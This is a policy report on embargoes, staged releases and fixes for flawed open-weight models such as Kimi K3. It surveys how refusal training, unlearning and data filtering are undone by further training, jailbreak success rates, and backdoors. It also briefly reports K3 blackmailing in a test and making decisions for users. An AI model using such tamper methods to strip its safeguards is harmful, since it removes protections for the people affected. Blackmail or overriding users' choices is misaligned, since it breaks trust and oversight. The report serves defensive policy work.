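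| Public weights | Anyone | Nearly anything | Those who choose to install it |

Letting testers train the model further on the developer's servers is probably the best compromise for most open-weight releases. Attackers will retrain the model after release, so testers should be able to do the same first, and this way they can do it without having a copy of the weights. But the developer can see what the testers are doing, which may bother independent researchers, and some methods of examining a model's internals work only with direct access to the weights.

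Hosted providers have a stronger reason to receive the weights early because they have to make the model run on their own hardware. But they do not need the final weights during testing. A developer could give them an untrained model with the same architecture and size to set up their systems, then send the real weights in the last few days before release. This would limit the number of outside copies while the developer might still change the model, and it would spare hosts from preparing a version that the developer then withdraws.

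Even a careful limited-release stage will miss some weaknesses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives a common argument for open release, which is that many more researchers can then audit a model and find its weaknesses. They may well find more than a small group could in a few weeks, but once the model is open, the developer can only offer a new version.

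### How long a stage needs to be

A stage can produce a fix only if someone finds the flaw, the developer corrects it, and testers check the corrected model. UK AISI and CAISI published their results seven days after K3's launch. If a second round had also taken seven days, testing would have needed 14 days, and Moonshot had allowed 11. Even if the testers shared their findings with Moonshot a few days before publishing them, that would have left no time to correct the model.

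The time needed varies a lot between flaws:

- **Unsafe behaviour in ordinary use** can show up within days if enough people try the model. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after the update. A short public API stage suits this kind of flaw well.
- **Jailbreaks** have no natural end point, because testers can always look for another one. A developer has to decide how much effort an attack should take, then stop.
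- **Dangerous capabilities** may take only a week or two to measure, but removing one reliably could mean retraining from scratch without some of the data. That takes months.
- **Backdoors** may escape a stage of any length if nobody happens to try the trigger. Checking the training data and limiting who can alter it is likely to help more than waiting.

A longer stage also gives the weights more time to leak if people outside the company have them. If the chance of a leak were 0.2% a day, an invented figure, the weights would have a 2% chance of leaking during an 11-day stage and a 16% chance during a 90-day stage. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the weights on their own servers during a long stage. But when testers have found a serious problem, the risk of a leak isn't a strong reason to cut the stage short, since publishing makes the loss of control certain.

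Still, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months without altering the model. A long staged release is useful only if the developer is prepared to act on the results.

### What testers can do with a bad result

UK AISI and CAISI could publish their findings about K3, but they had no power to delay its release. The recently introduced approval windows for new AI models are voluntary, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI's reviewers could similarly make recommendations, but OpenAI decided which to accept.

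Publishing test results can still put pressure on a developer if it happens in time. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion piece by a former US official, says that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government kept the results internal for months. By contrast, the results of the two governments' K3 assessment reached the public while Moonshot could still have acted on them.

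The piece proposes initially voluntary testing standards that cloud companies and government buyers could later write into their contracts. This might work on a developer that wants large Western hosts to carry its model, because a host could refuse until the developer had answered the testers' findings. The threat would be weaker against a developer whose users mostly run local copies or use hosts elsewhere.

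A legal power to stop a release would be stronger, but it would risk long delays and misuse. The DeepSeek-R1 delay was unrelated to the testing, but if Moonshot had needed permission to release its model, a similar delay could have held it up for months. Officials might also block a model for trade reasons and cite safety, which is a concern because the US is already considering restrictions on Chinese models. A fixed deadline for testers would limit both problems. If testers reported a serious flaw by the deadline, the developer would have to fix it or publish its reasons for releasing the model anyway.

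Testers also need the right access. UK AISI and CAISI based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate was less certain than those for other models. UK AISI had planned to test K3 more fully after the weights came out. That makes sense for understanding the model, but fuller testing should come before release if the goal is to fix it.

### The pressure to publish

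Moonshot had strong reasons to keep to its date. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not, under a licence that required the larger hosts to make an agreement with it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Alibaba previewed a rival model at about the same time and promised to publish its weights too. Each week of delay might have reduced Moonshot's lead.

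Moonshot's fixed date for releasing the weights made a delay more awkward, because the company had announced it at launch, hosts were getting ready, and a public countdown was running. When Altman postponed gpt-oss, OpenAI also had a launch planned and rivals gaining ground, but it earned most of its money from closed models and could afford to wait. It also avoided promising a new date before the tests were done. Other developers could easily do the same by announcing that the weights will follow once testing is complete and giving an estimated date.

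Over a longer period, pressure can also lead a developer to limit a model's dangerous abilities. On 24 October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had not yet published the weights. Moonshot may have been responding to the July assessment or to wider fear of AI-powered attacks. It made the change while it still controlled every copy of K3.1 Pro, but people who had downloaded K3 in July could keep using that more permissive model.

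## Experiments on whether fixes built into weights last

Even if a developer fixes a model before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, the fix may not last, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further and may undo the change.

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a fix. Researchers usually measure it in training steps or tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of text. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words.

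A fix that users want, such as removing a backdoor, only has to survive normal use, but a fix against misuse has to survive attempts by anyone with the weights to restore the old behaviour.

### What each kind of fix changes

In refusal training, the developer gives a finished model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model tends to answer, but the knowledge behind the answers mostly stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of this training as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain.

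Unlearning also works on a finished model, but it targets the model's internal calculations. RMU, a widely used method, pushes the model's activations towards random values when it processes text on the unwanted subject and keeps them unchanged for other text. Circuit breaking is similar. Both methods disrupt the model's use of what it has learned, but further training can often recover the knowledge.

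In filtering, the developer removes documents about a subject from the data before training, so the model never learns most of it. Someone who wants the model to have the ability then has to teach it the subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* why the timing matters. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives the model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training mostly makes those abilities usable. Once the model has an ability, it is extremely hard to remove.

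### Refusals and unlearning under attack

Many researchers have tried to make refusals and unlearning harder to undo. Those who propose a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives a lower estimate of dozens of examples and a matter of minutes.

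The largest comparison so far supports the view that fixes built into weights don't last. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a broken model is little use to an attacker. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74.

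Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, and most of the five did no better than the ordinary version. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but hardening had damaged the model. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version.

Hossain and colleagues also found that inventors and outsiders probably disagree because a defence can look strong when the test attack stops early. A defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, but the score was at least 0.82 under a full-strength attack. Most of the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but models with 32 and 70 billion were no harder to alter in smaller tests.

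### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data lasts longer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the data for some models, and for others they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest version removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents. A less strict version sent flagged documents to a small AI classifier that could keep the harmless ones. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

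The strictest filter reduced the model's score on one test of the unwanted biology from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. The model's average score on general tests barely changed, going from 56.1% to 55.5%.

The team then attacked its own models by training them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. This is by far the best result for any defence of a language model that size. But the team was testing its own defence, and such results have tended to shrink when others ran the tests.

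Filtering failed when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the team both provided the abstract and trained the model further.

It is unclear how much this weakness matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows no biology might also search the biology literature badly, but they knew of no test of this in large models. The weakness probably matters more now that many models search the web during ordinary tasks.

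### Later studies of filtering

Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical tokens from documents and kept the rest. Undoing this took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was only 1.5 times as resistant to being undone as RMU, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reported.

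*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to push the model away from the subject. For a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore its lost ability, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

That is a twentyfold improvement from a low base, equivalent to going from one novel's worth of text to about 20. A single AI chip can train a model of this size on 20 novels in minutes.

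These numbers also look inconsistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood training on hundreds of millions of tokens, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about biology. A model may pick up a subject's vocabulary and style well before its facts. The models also differed in size and training, so a figure from one of these studies doesn't show how resistant filtering is in general.

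In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to undo data filtering. They removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised models that learn from protein sequences. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost $47 to $79 in computing. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

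Both prices assume that the attacker already has suitable data, and getting it may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used, which cover weapons-related subjects only indirectly, cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. But if one attacker does the work and publishes the altered weights, everyone else can download them.

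Researchers disagree about whether larger models will be harder to restore. In the protein models, restoring the smallest cost well under a dollar, while restoring the largest cost $47 to $79. The share of the original training that an attacker had to repeat also rose with model size. Rathi and Radford, however, found that this share fell as their language models grew. The disagreement matters because the models that worry people most are hundreds of times larger than any of these.

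### Knowledge and habits

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data, and less well on habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' experiments, in which models with toxic text filtered out of their training data were sometimes easier to mislead than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs specific facts to help with a pathogen, but not to be abusive or go along with a bad request.

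If they are right, filtering cannot be a lasting fix for jailbreaks or sycophancy. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills without also removing defensive ones.

Making a model worse at one subject can also make it worse at related ones. Models that Rathi and Radford or Glarou and Jaggi trained to be bad at medicine also became somewhat worse at biology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes filtering as doing no harm to performance on unrelated tasks, and the experiments mostly support this.

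Filtering training data by token has not, so far, left a model too ignorant of a dangerous subject to recognise it and refuse, which was one worry about filtering. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many others. Their model trained with whole documents filtered out, however, refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

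### What OpenAI found with gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it against a much better-funded attacker than the ones in these academic studies. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars of computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it. When they trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its other abilities.

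OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full biology data. The two did about equally well on biology.

This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. A model trained on half the documents about a subject may learn most of what it would from all of them. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends heavily on how developers do it. They add that comparisons are hard because companies seldom publish how much they removed.

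OpenAI based its decision to release the model on the retrained version staying below the "High" danger threshold, not on either safeguard. After further training on biology, gpt-oss still did worse on most of the company's tests than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that threshold. Further training on hacking barely improved its results on the hacking tests, which the original model had never refused anyway.

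This is a sensible way to judge an open-weight release because it assumes the refusals are already lost. Wallace and colleagues did not test the complete worst case, since they did not try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The method also stops working once a model is capable enough. The team expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level, and said developers would then need new methods. Kimi K3 wrote exploits when testers told it to, which suggests that some developers may release such models before those methods exist.

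### Flaws that work on unaltered models

Many attacks don't require changing the weights. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 separate prompts designed to get past its safeguards, and also tried to get past them over longer conversations. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

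| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| **Average** | **13.1%** | **64.2%** |

Cisco sells products that protect against such attacks, and it used its own testing tool with an AI model as the judge, so the exact rates may be somewhat inaccurate. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma was also a very small model and may sometimes have followed long conversations too poorly for the attack to work. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap between single prompts and conversations in the other seven models, because the gap is so large.

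These rates suggest that a single new jailbreak is often not worth an embargo. If attacks already succeed in nearly two in three conversations, an attacker who hasn't heard of the latest jailbreak can use an older one. Secrecy would be more useful for a model that resists almost all other jailbreaks, or for a jailbreak that also works on well-defended closed models.

### What willing users need from a fix

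A company that offers one of these models to customers would benefit from better refusal training or a filter, even though an attacker with a local copy could remove either. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says that removable safeguards can still prevent accidental harm and stop unsophisticated misuse.

But even users who willingly install a fix can undo it by accident. Companies often train an open-weight model further on their own documents, and Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless training made models more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly wore away circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. A company could install corrected weights, adapt them to its business, and bring back the flaw without noticing.

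A fix for willing users should therefore survive routine customisation. Where it can't, the developer could supply test prompts with the new weights so users can check whether the fix remains after further training. For a jailbreak or a backdoor, those prompts would reveal the flaw, so the developer would have to withhold them until the embargo ended.

### Time and cost against a two-week embargo

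The fixes that last longest also take longest to make. This table compares making them with undoing them.

| Fix | Time to make | Effort to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter on prompts and answers | Probably days | Almost none for someone with a local copy |
| Refusal training or unlearning | Probably days, plus testing | From dozens of examples to several hundred steps |
| Filtering the training data | About a week for a small model, probably months for a large one | Up to 10,000 steps in the best case, or about $50 if the attacker has the data |
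| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | Similar to filtering | About 20 times as much text as filtering alone, for a model of 1 billion parameters |

Filtering is cheap if the developer does it before the original training run, but adding it later means retraining the model from scratch. For each model in *Deep Ignorance*, training took about five days on 128 high-end AI chips. At the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one run would cost about $63,000, more than 1,000 times their estimate for undoing the filter.

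The filtering took another day and a half. A developer with the chips, data and filter ready could filter the data and retrain a model of this size in six and a half days. If outside testers then needed seven days, as they did for Kimi K3, the whole repair would take 13 and a half days, just under the 14 that linux-distros allows.

Larger models would not fit. If a model needed 100 times as much computing and the developer had ten times as many chips, training alone would take about 50 days. Casper and colleagues warn that a mistake in the filter may show up only at the end of a long run, in which case the developer might have to start again. Two such runs would take more than three months.

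After release, a filtered replacement would also do little against misuse, even if it resisted tampering well, because attackers can keep the original weights. Tamper resistance therefore matters mainly in the first version a developer publishes. A later fix can still protect users who choose to install it, and for them refusal training or a filter may be good enough. Those are also the fixes a developer has some chance of finishing within a two-week embargo.

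Developers may be able to prepare a durable fix in advance. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that steers dangerous knowledge into a small set of the model's parameters during training, which the developer can delete before release. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. If testers found a dangerous ability during a staged release, the developer could remove it without months of retraining, but only if the developer had guessed the right subject before training began.

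## What hosted providers can fix, and what they cannot reach

A developer may manage to write a filter or add some refusal training within a two-week embargo, but somebody still has to install the fix. Hosted providers are responsible for doing this for their users.

Some companies that sell access to a model do not run it themselves. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, distinguishes firms that run Kimi K3 on their own chips from resellers that forward each request to another company. A reseller's customers get a fix only when the company running the model installs it.

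It isn't always obvious which company that is. Microsoft offers K3 to users of its Azure cloud, but TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI supplies the software and computing capacity. Microsoft's listing, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product". An embargo list that included Microsoft but not Fireworks would leave out the company that has to act.

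### What a host can change

A host can download corrected weights quickly. Willison gives K3's download size as 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. Getting a new model to run well takes longer. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* describes how Baseten, a host that received the weights before the public did, prepared the model. Its engineers set up the hardware, tried early versions of two serving programs, checked the model's answers, tuned the system for speed and then deployed it in several regions.

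Most of that work would carry over to a corrected version with the same design. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October, is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Hosts could therefore probably adopt it faster than they adopted K3, though they would still have to test it.

However, a successor can fix one flaw and make another worse. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for K3. A host that replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro to limit hacking would be offering attackers a model that is much better at exploiting software flaws.

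A filter is usually faster to install than new weights, and the host can remove it if it causes trouble. But a crude filter can block legitimate use, as Moonshot's own filter for K3 did when it blocked most of the harmless questions in one biology set. A filter can also reveal the flaw if one host switches it on before the agreed date, because a customer may notice that a certain kind of prompt has stopped working there but still works elsewhere. Hosts could prepare the filter privately and switch it on together, but their customers would stay exposed until then.

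Hosts can also change the code around the model, which in Baseten's experience causes most quality problems in hosted models. One part of it is the chat template, a small file that controls how the host combines instructions, earlier messages and the user's new message into one text for the model to read. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 model had trouble using outside tools on the serving program vLLM. The fix included corrected templates that Moonshot published after the model's release, and users only had to fetch a small file.

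A host could use the template to add a standing instruction against an unsafe habit, such as K3's tendency to make decisions for users. It could also strip text that imitates the template's markers, which some jailbreaks rely on. Neither change would remove a dangerous capability.

The makers of serving programs belong on an embargo list too. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced working support on the day the weights came out, after about a week of public previews. Many people with local copies use the same programs, and they may install a routine vLLM update even if they would never replace the weights. A fix in vLLM could therefore reach some copies that neither the developer nor a host can change.

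Sometimes a host might need to change only a setting. Moonshot's service always makes K3 reason before it answers, while DeepInfra, another host, lets customers turn the reasoning off. This setting may be one reason K3 blackmailed more often in Agarwal's test at Together AI, where the reasoning was off. If so, hosts could reduce the problem by removing that option.

A host's last resort is to withdraw the model, much as administrators took websites offline when the PHP secret came out. This is hard to sustain when customers have built products on the model. Together AI (2026) promises 99% uptime to customers who reserve capacity, which allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Contracts may make exceptions for emergencies, but a host will probably want strong evidence of harm before it switches off a popular model for a week.

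Two features of hosted services weaken all these options:

- **Customised models.** Together lets customers train K3 further on their own data and then runs the result for them. Replacing the shared weights does not change these versions. The host can put a filter in front of them, but the customer has to repeat or at least retest the training.
- **Privacy promises.** Together and DeepInfra both advertise that they retain no customer data. A host that learns of a jailbreak under such a promise cannot search old conversations to see who has already used it.

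### Rapid Reset, 2023

Large internet companies have already used an embargo in roughly this way. In August 2023, attackers began exploiting a weakness in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to request web pages. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection and cancel any of them. In the technique that became known as Rapid Reset, the attackers repeatedly sent requests and immediately cancelled them. A cancelled request no longer counted towards the limit on open requests, but the server had already started work on it.

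Google recorded an attack of 398 million requests a second, compared with a previous record of 46 million. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, recorded 201 million from a network of only about 20,000 hijacked machines, and Amazon recorded 155 million. The three companies built defences into their own networks and warned makers of web-server software. The companies disclosed the attacks together on 10 October, about six and a half weeks after Cloudflare first noticed them.

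By then, websites behind the three networks had protection that their owners had not needed to install. People who ran their own servers had to patch them or change their settings, and many heard about the flaw on the same day as potential attackers.

AI hosts could copy the arrangement, but it would be harder for them. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon had all seen the attack in their own traffic, so nobody had to convince them it was real. It also threatened their own services. A jailbreak may not harm the host directly, and may look like ordinary use.

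The defence against Rapid Reset protected the attack's victims, but an AI host that blocks a jailbreak protects people from misuse only if the attacker cannot use the same prompt elsewhere.

### How much of Kimi K3's use runs through hosts

K3 is about as favourable a case for hosted fixes as an open-weight model can be, because it is so large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Baseten needs eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run one copy. According to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. Eight seem to be enough to hold the model, while the larger cluster is probably for serving many people efficiently.

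Fireworks sells hosting, so it has a reason to emphasise the difficulty of self-hosting K3. But a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, cites analysts who expect few customers to run K3 on their own equipment.

No good public figure exists for the hosted share of K3's use, or of open-weight model use in general. Hosts rarely publish their full traffic, and nobody can count use on private machines. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a host with thousands of customers, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly. K3's hosted share is probably very high, but the share for a model that runs on a laptop could be low.

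Even with a very high share, hosts might not be able to prevent misuse. Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists Moonshot AI's model with a compatible server, so an organisation can buy equipment to run it. A user commenting on Moonshot AI's release page guessed that the hardware would cost about $1 million.

An attacker could also rent the chips. At an invented price of $10 an hour for each GB300, eight would cost $1,920 a day. That is too much for casual misuse but affordable for a state or a successful criminal group. The company renting out the chips would not necessarily know which model was running on them.

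### The Kimi K3 licence

K3's licence gives Moonshot AI more influence over hosts than most developers of open-weight models have. A company that sells access to models as a service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue from all sources of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud platform selling model access exceeds it. Kimi K2's licence required large businesses only to display the model's name.

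The requirement extends to altered versions of K3, so a host cannot avoid it by training the model a little further. It does not apply to:

- companies that use K3 internally and give no third party access to it or its outputs;
- products that use the model only within a specific feature;
- services that merely forward requests to another host;
- hosts whose groups earn less than the threshold.

Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to install fixes. A workable clause would give the host a few days to install the fix or an equivalent filter, and require it to keep the flaw secret until the agreed date. The host would also need the right to reject corrected weights that failed its own tests, because a bad update from Moonshot could break customers' products.

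No known agreement contains such a duty. The licence has no clause on updates, and Moonshot, which provides the model "as is", does not promise to produce fixes either. Together's public summary of the partnership covers launch-day access to every future open-weight Moonshot model and says Moonshot validated the quality of Together's K3 service, but it does not mention installing fixes or retiring old versions.

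Other agreements are private. In August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to The Jerusalem Post. The companies had not yet settled access to data or checks on the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. By 17 November, DeepInfra listed Amazon's Bedrock service as a K3 host, so Amazon has presumably reached some agreement too. Any of these contracts could require the host to update, but the reported negotiations were about money and data.

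The agreements are useful even without that duty, because they give Moonshot a business contact at nearly every large host and a financial reason to stay in touch. A developer whose licence lets anyone host its model may have to find its hosts before it can warn them.

But the US government might cut off this contact. Interconnected argues that a signed contract exposes hosts to sanctions and to rules that let the Commerce Department block transactions with foreign adversaries. It was less clear that the government could stop a US company from simply downloading a model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If he did, US hosts might have to stop serving K3, or at least stop working with Moonshot, the company best able to repair it. People with local copies could keep using them.

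### Moonshot's checks on its hosts

A contract helps only if the developer can tell whether hosts have complied. Moonshot already checks how accurately hosts run its models. After it released an earlier model, K2 Thinking, users complained that it scored worse than expected on some tests. Moonshot traced a significant share of these complaints to incorrect settings and began to enforce the correct ones in its own service. It also found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' services.

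Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the company's response, a set of six tests called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that the first test checks whether a host rejects requests with setting values that Moonshot does not allow. The other tests cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, solving long mathematics problems, using tools and writing software. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models for testing and plans to keep a public leaderboard of their results.

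None of the six tests measures safety, but Moonshot could add one that does. It could send each host the jailbreak that a fix should block and see whether the model still complied. The test would need several reworded versions of the jailbreak, because a host might otherwise block the exact prompt and leave the flaw in place. It would take minutes and show Moonshot which hosts were late in applying the fix. Moonshot has published most of its current tests, but it would have to keep this one private during an embargo.

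The existing tests could even discourage hosts from adding safeguards. A filter that blocks some harmless requests makes a hosted model less like Moonshot's official version and might lower the host's score. Moonshot would need to tell hosts which changes it wanted and allow for them in the leaderboard.

### What Hugging Face can do

Hugging Face stores the files for most well-known open-weight models. It can help people who have not yet downloaded a flawed model and some who already have.

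| Action | Who benefits | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights or the chat template | New downloaders, and systems that fetch the latest files when they start | Anyone running a saved copy or a fixed version |
| Add a warning or a link to a newer model | People who read the page | Automated systems |
| Remove or block the files | People who would have downloaded them | Existing holders, and people who find another copy |
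| Write to registered users | People who gave the developer their contact details | Anyone who got the files from someone else |

Replacing the files on Hugging Face can work almost like a patch channel. The usual instructions for K3 have a program load the model by its Hugging Face name. By default, the program checks for newer files when it starts and downloads any that have changed. Some people running K3 on private machines will therefore only need to restart the program to get a fix.

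Careful administrators often prevent automatic updates by choosing one exact version. They have good reasons, since an update could break their product, and someone who took over the developer's account could send them a backdoor. Disconnected machines will not receive the update, and people who want to keep the flaw will not install it.

Hugging Face can also act without the developer. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on offensive forum posts. But it normally leaves the files to their owners. When K3's page lacked a tag needed to enable hosted providers, a Hugging Face employee opened a public request, merve's *[HF Staff] this tag is required to enable inference providers, please merge!*, and waited for Moonshot to accept it.

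Some developers make people register before downloading a model, which gives the developers a list of addresses for later warnings. K3's release page offered a more limited sign-up, for "a single email" when the weights came out (Hugging Face, *Upcoming release*, 2026). A similar sign-up for security notices would be simple to add.

Removing files works less well because other people upload them again. In August 2024, Runway took down its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, without a public explanation. Stanford researchers had earlier found child abuse images in the model's training dataset and urged sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. Other users soon uploaded the model to Hugging Face again. K3 has spread in the same way. Another user has a set of its weight files in storage on the site, along with Moonshot AI's model card.

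Many copies are also no longer identical to the original. By early 2025, Alibaba had counted more than 100,000 models that others had derived from its Qwen family. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model they started from, so it could warn the owners of declared derivatives, but some uploaders never name the original. Owners who only compressed the weights can repeat the process on the corrected version in a few hours or days, but those who trained them further have much more to do.

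### How quickly people leave an old version

No one has measured how quickly people in general stop using superseded weights, so the 180-day half-life in the earlier copy-days example is a guess. The available cases suggest that many people keep using them for a long time.

Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 17 November, nine providers, including Moonshot, still appeared in the firm Artificial Analysis's speed tests of K3, although the firm had marked K3 as deprecated and recommended its successor. Even a developer, then, does not necessarily retire an old model as soon as it publishes a new one. However, twelve days is a short time for hosts to complete an ordinary upgrade, and they had no security warning to act on.

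Hosts have to consider customers who want a model to stay the same. Many applications request a model by its exact name, and their owners may have tested prompts and tools with that version. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, also offers the name "kimi-latest", which it can point to a newer model. Customers who choose that name accept changes in advance, so they should be easier to move to a corrected version.

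Older models can remain in use for years. Google released BERT, a small language model, in 2018, and in 2025 people and automated systems were still downloading it tens of millions of times a month. BERT is cheap to run and good enough for many simple tasks, so its users gain little from upgrading. K3 is expensive to run, so people may abandon it sooner when a better model of the same size appears.

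### Licences that ask users to update

Some developers have tried to use licences to make users update their models. OpenRAIL licences let people use and alter a model but prohibit certain harmful uses. Two early examples from 2022, for the language model BLOOM and the first version of Stable Diffusion, also required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

This clause may help a willing company, because a lawyer or security manager can point to it when someone asks whether the upgrade is worth the trouble. It is difficult to enforce against individuals because the developer usually does not know who they are or which version they have. The licences also reserved a right to update the model "through electronic means", but the developer cannot change a saved file that way.

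Stable Diffusion illustrates the problem. When Stability AI released version 2 in November 2022, many users disliked it because the company had removed most sexual images from the training data and the new version was, they found, worse at imitating artists and celebrities. Many stayed with 1.5, despite the clause in its licence. It was also unclear whether the clause applied, because Runway, not Stability AI, had published 1.5. The licence for Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, omitted the clause.

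A licence would be more likely to work if it only required users to install security fixes for the version they already use, since they may reasonably refuse a new model that does some jobs worse. This duty would be most useful for hosts, which are few enough for a developer to identify and check. Moonshot's licence already singles out large hosts.

### Hosts that do not cooperate

One late provider can undo much of a fix against misuse, because someone with a jailbreak could look for the provider that missed the deadline. OpenRouter lists more than 15 providers of K3. If 15 providers each had an independent 95% chance of installing a fix on time, the chance that all of them did would be about 46%. Well-meaning customers of the providers that installed the fix would still benefit.

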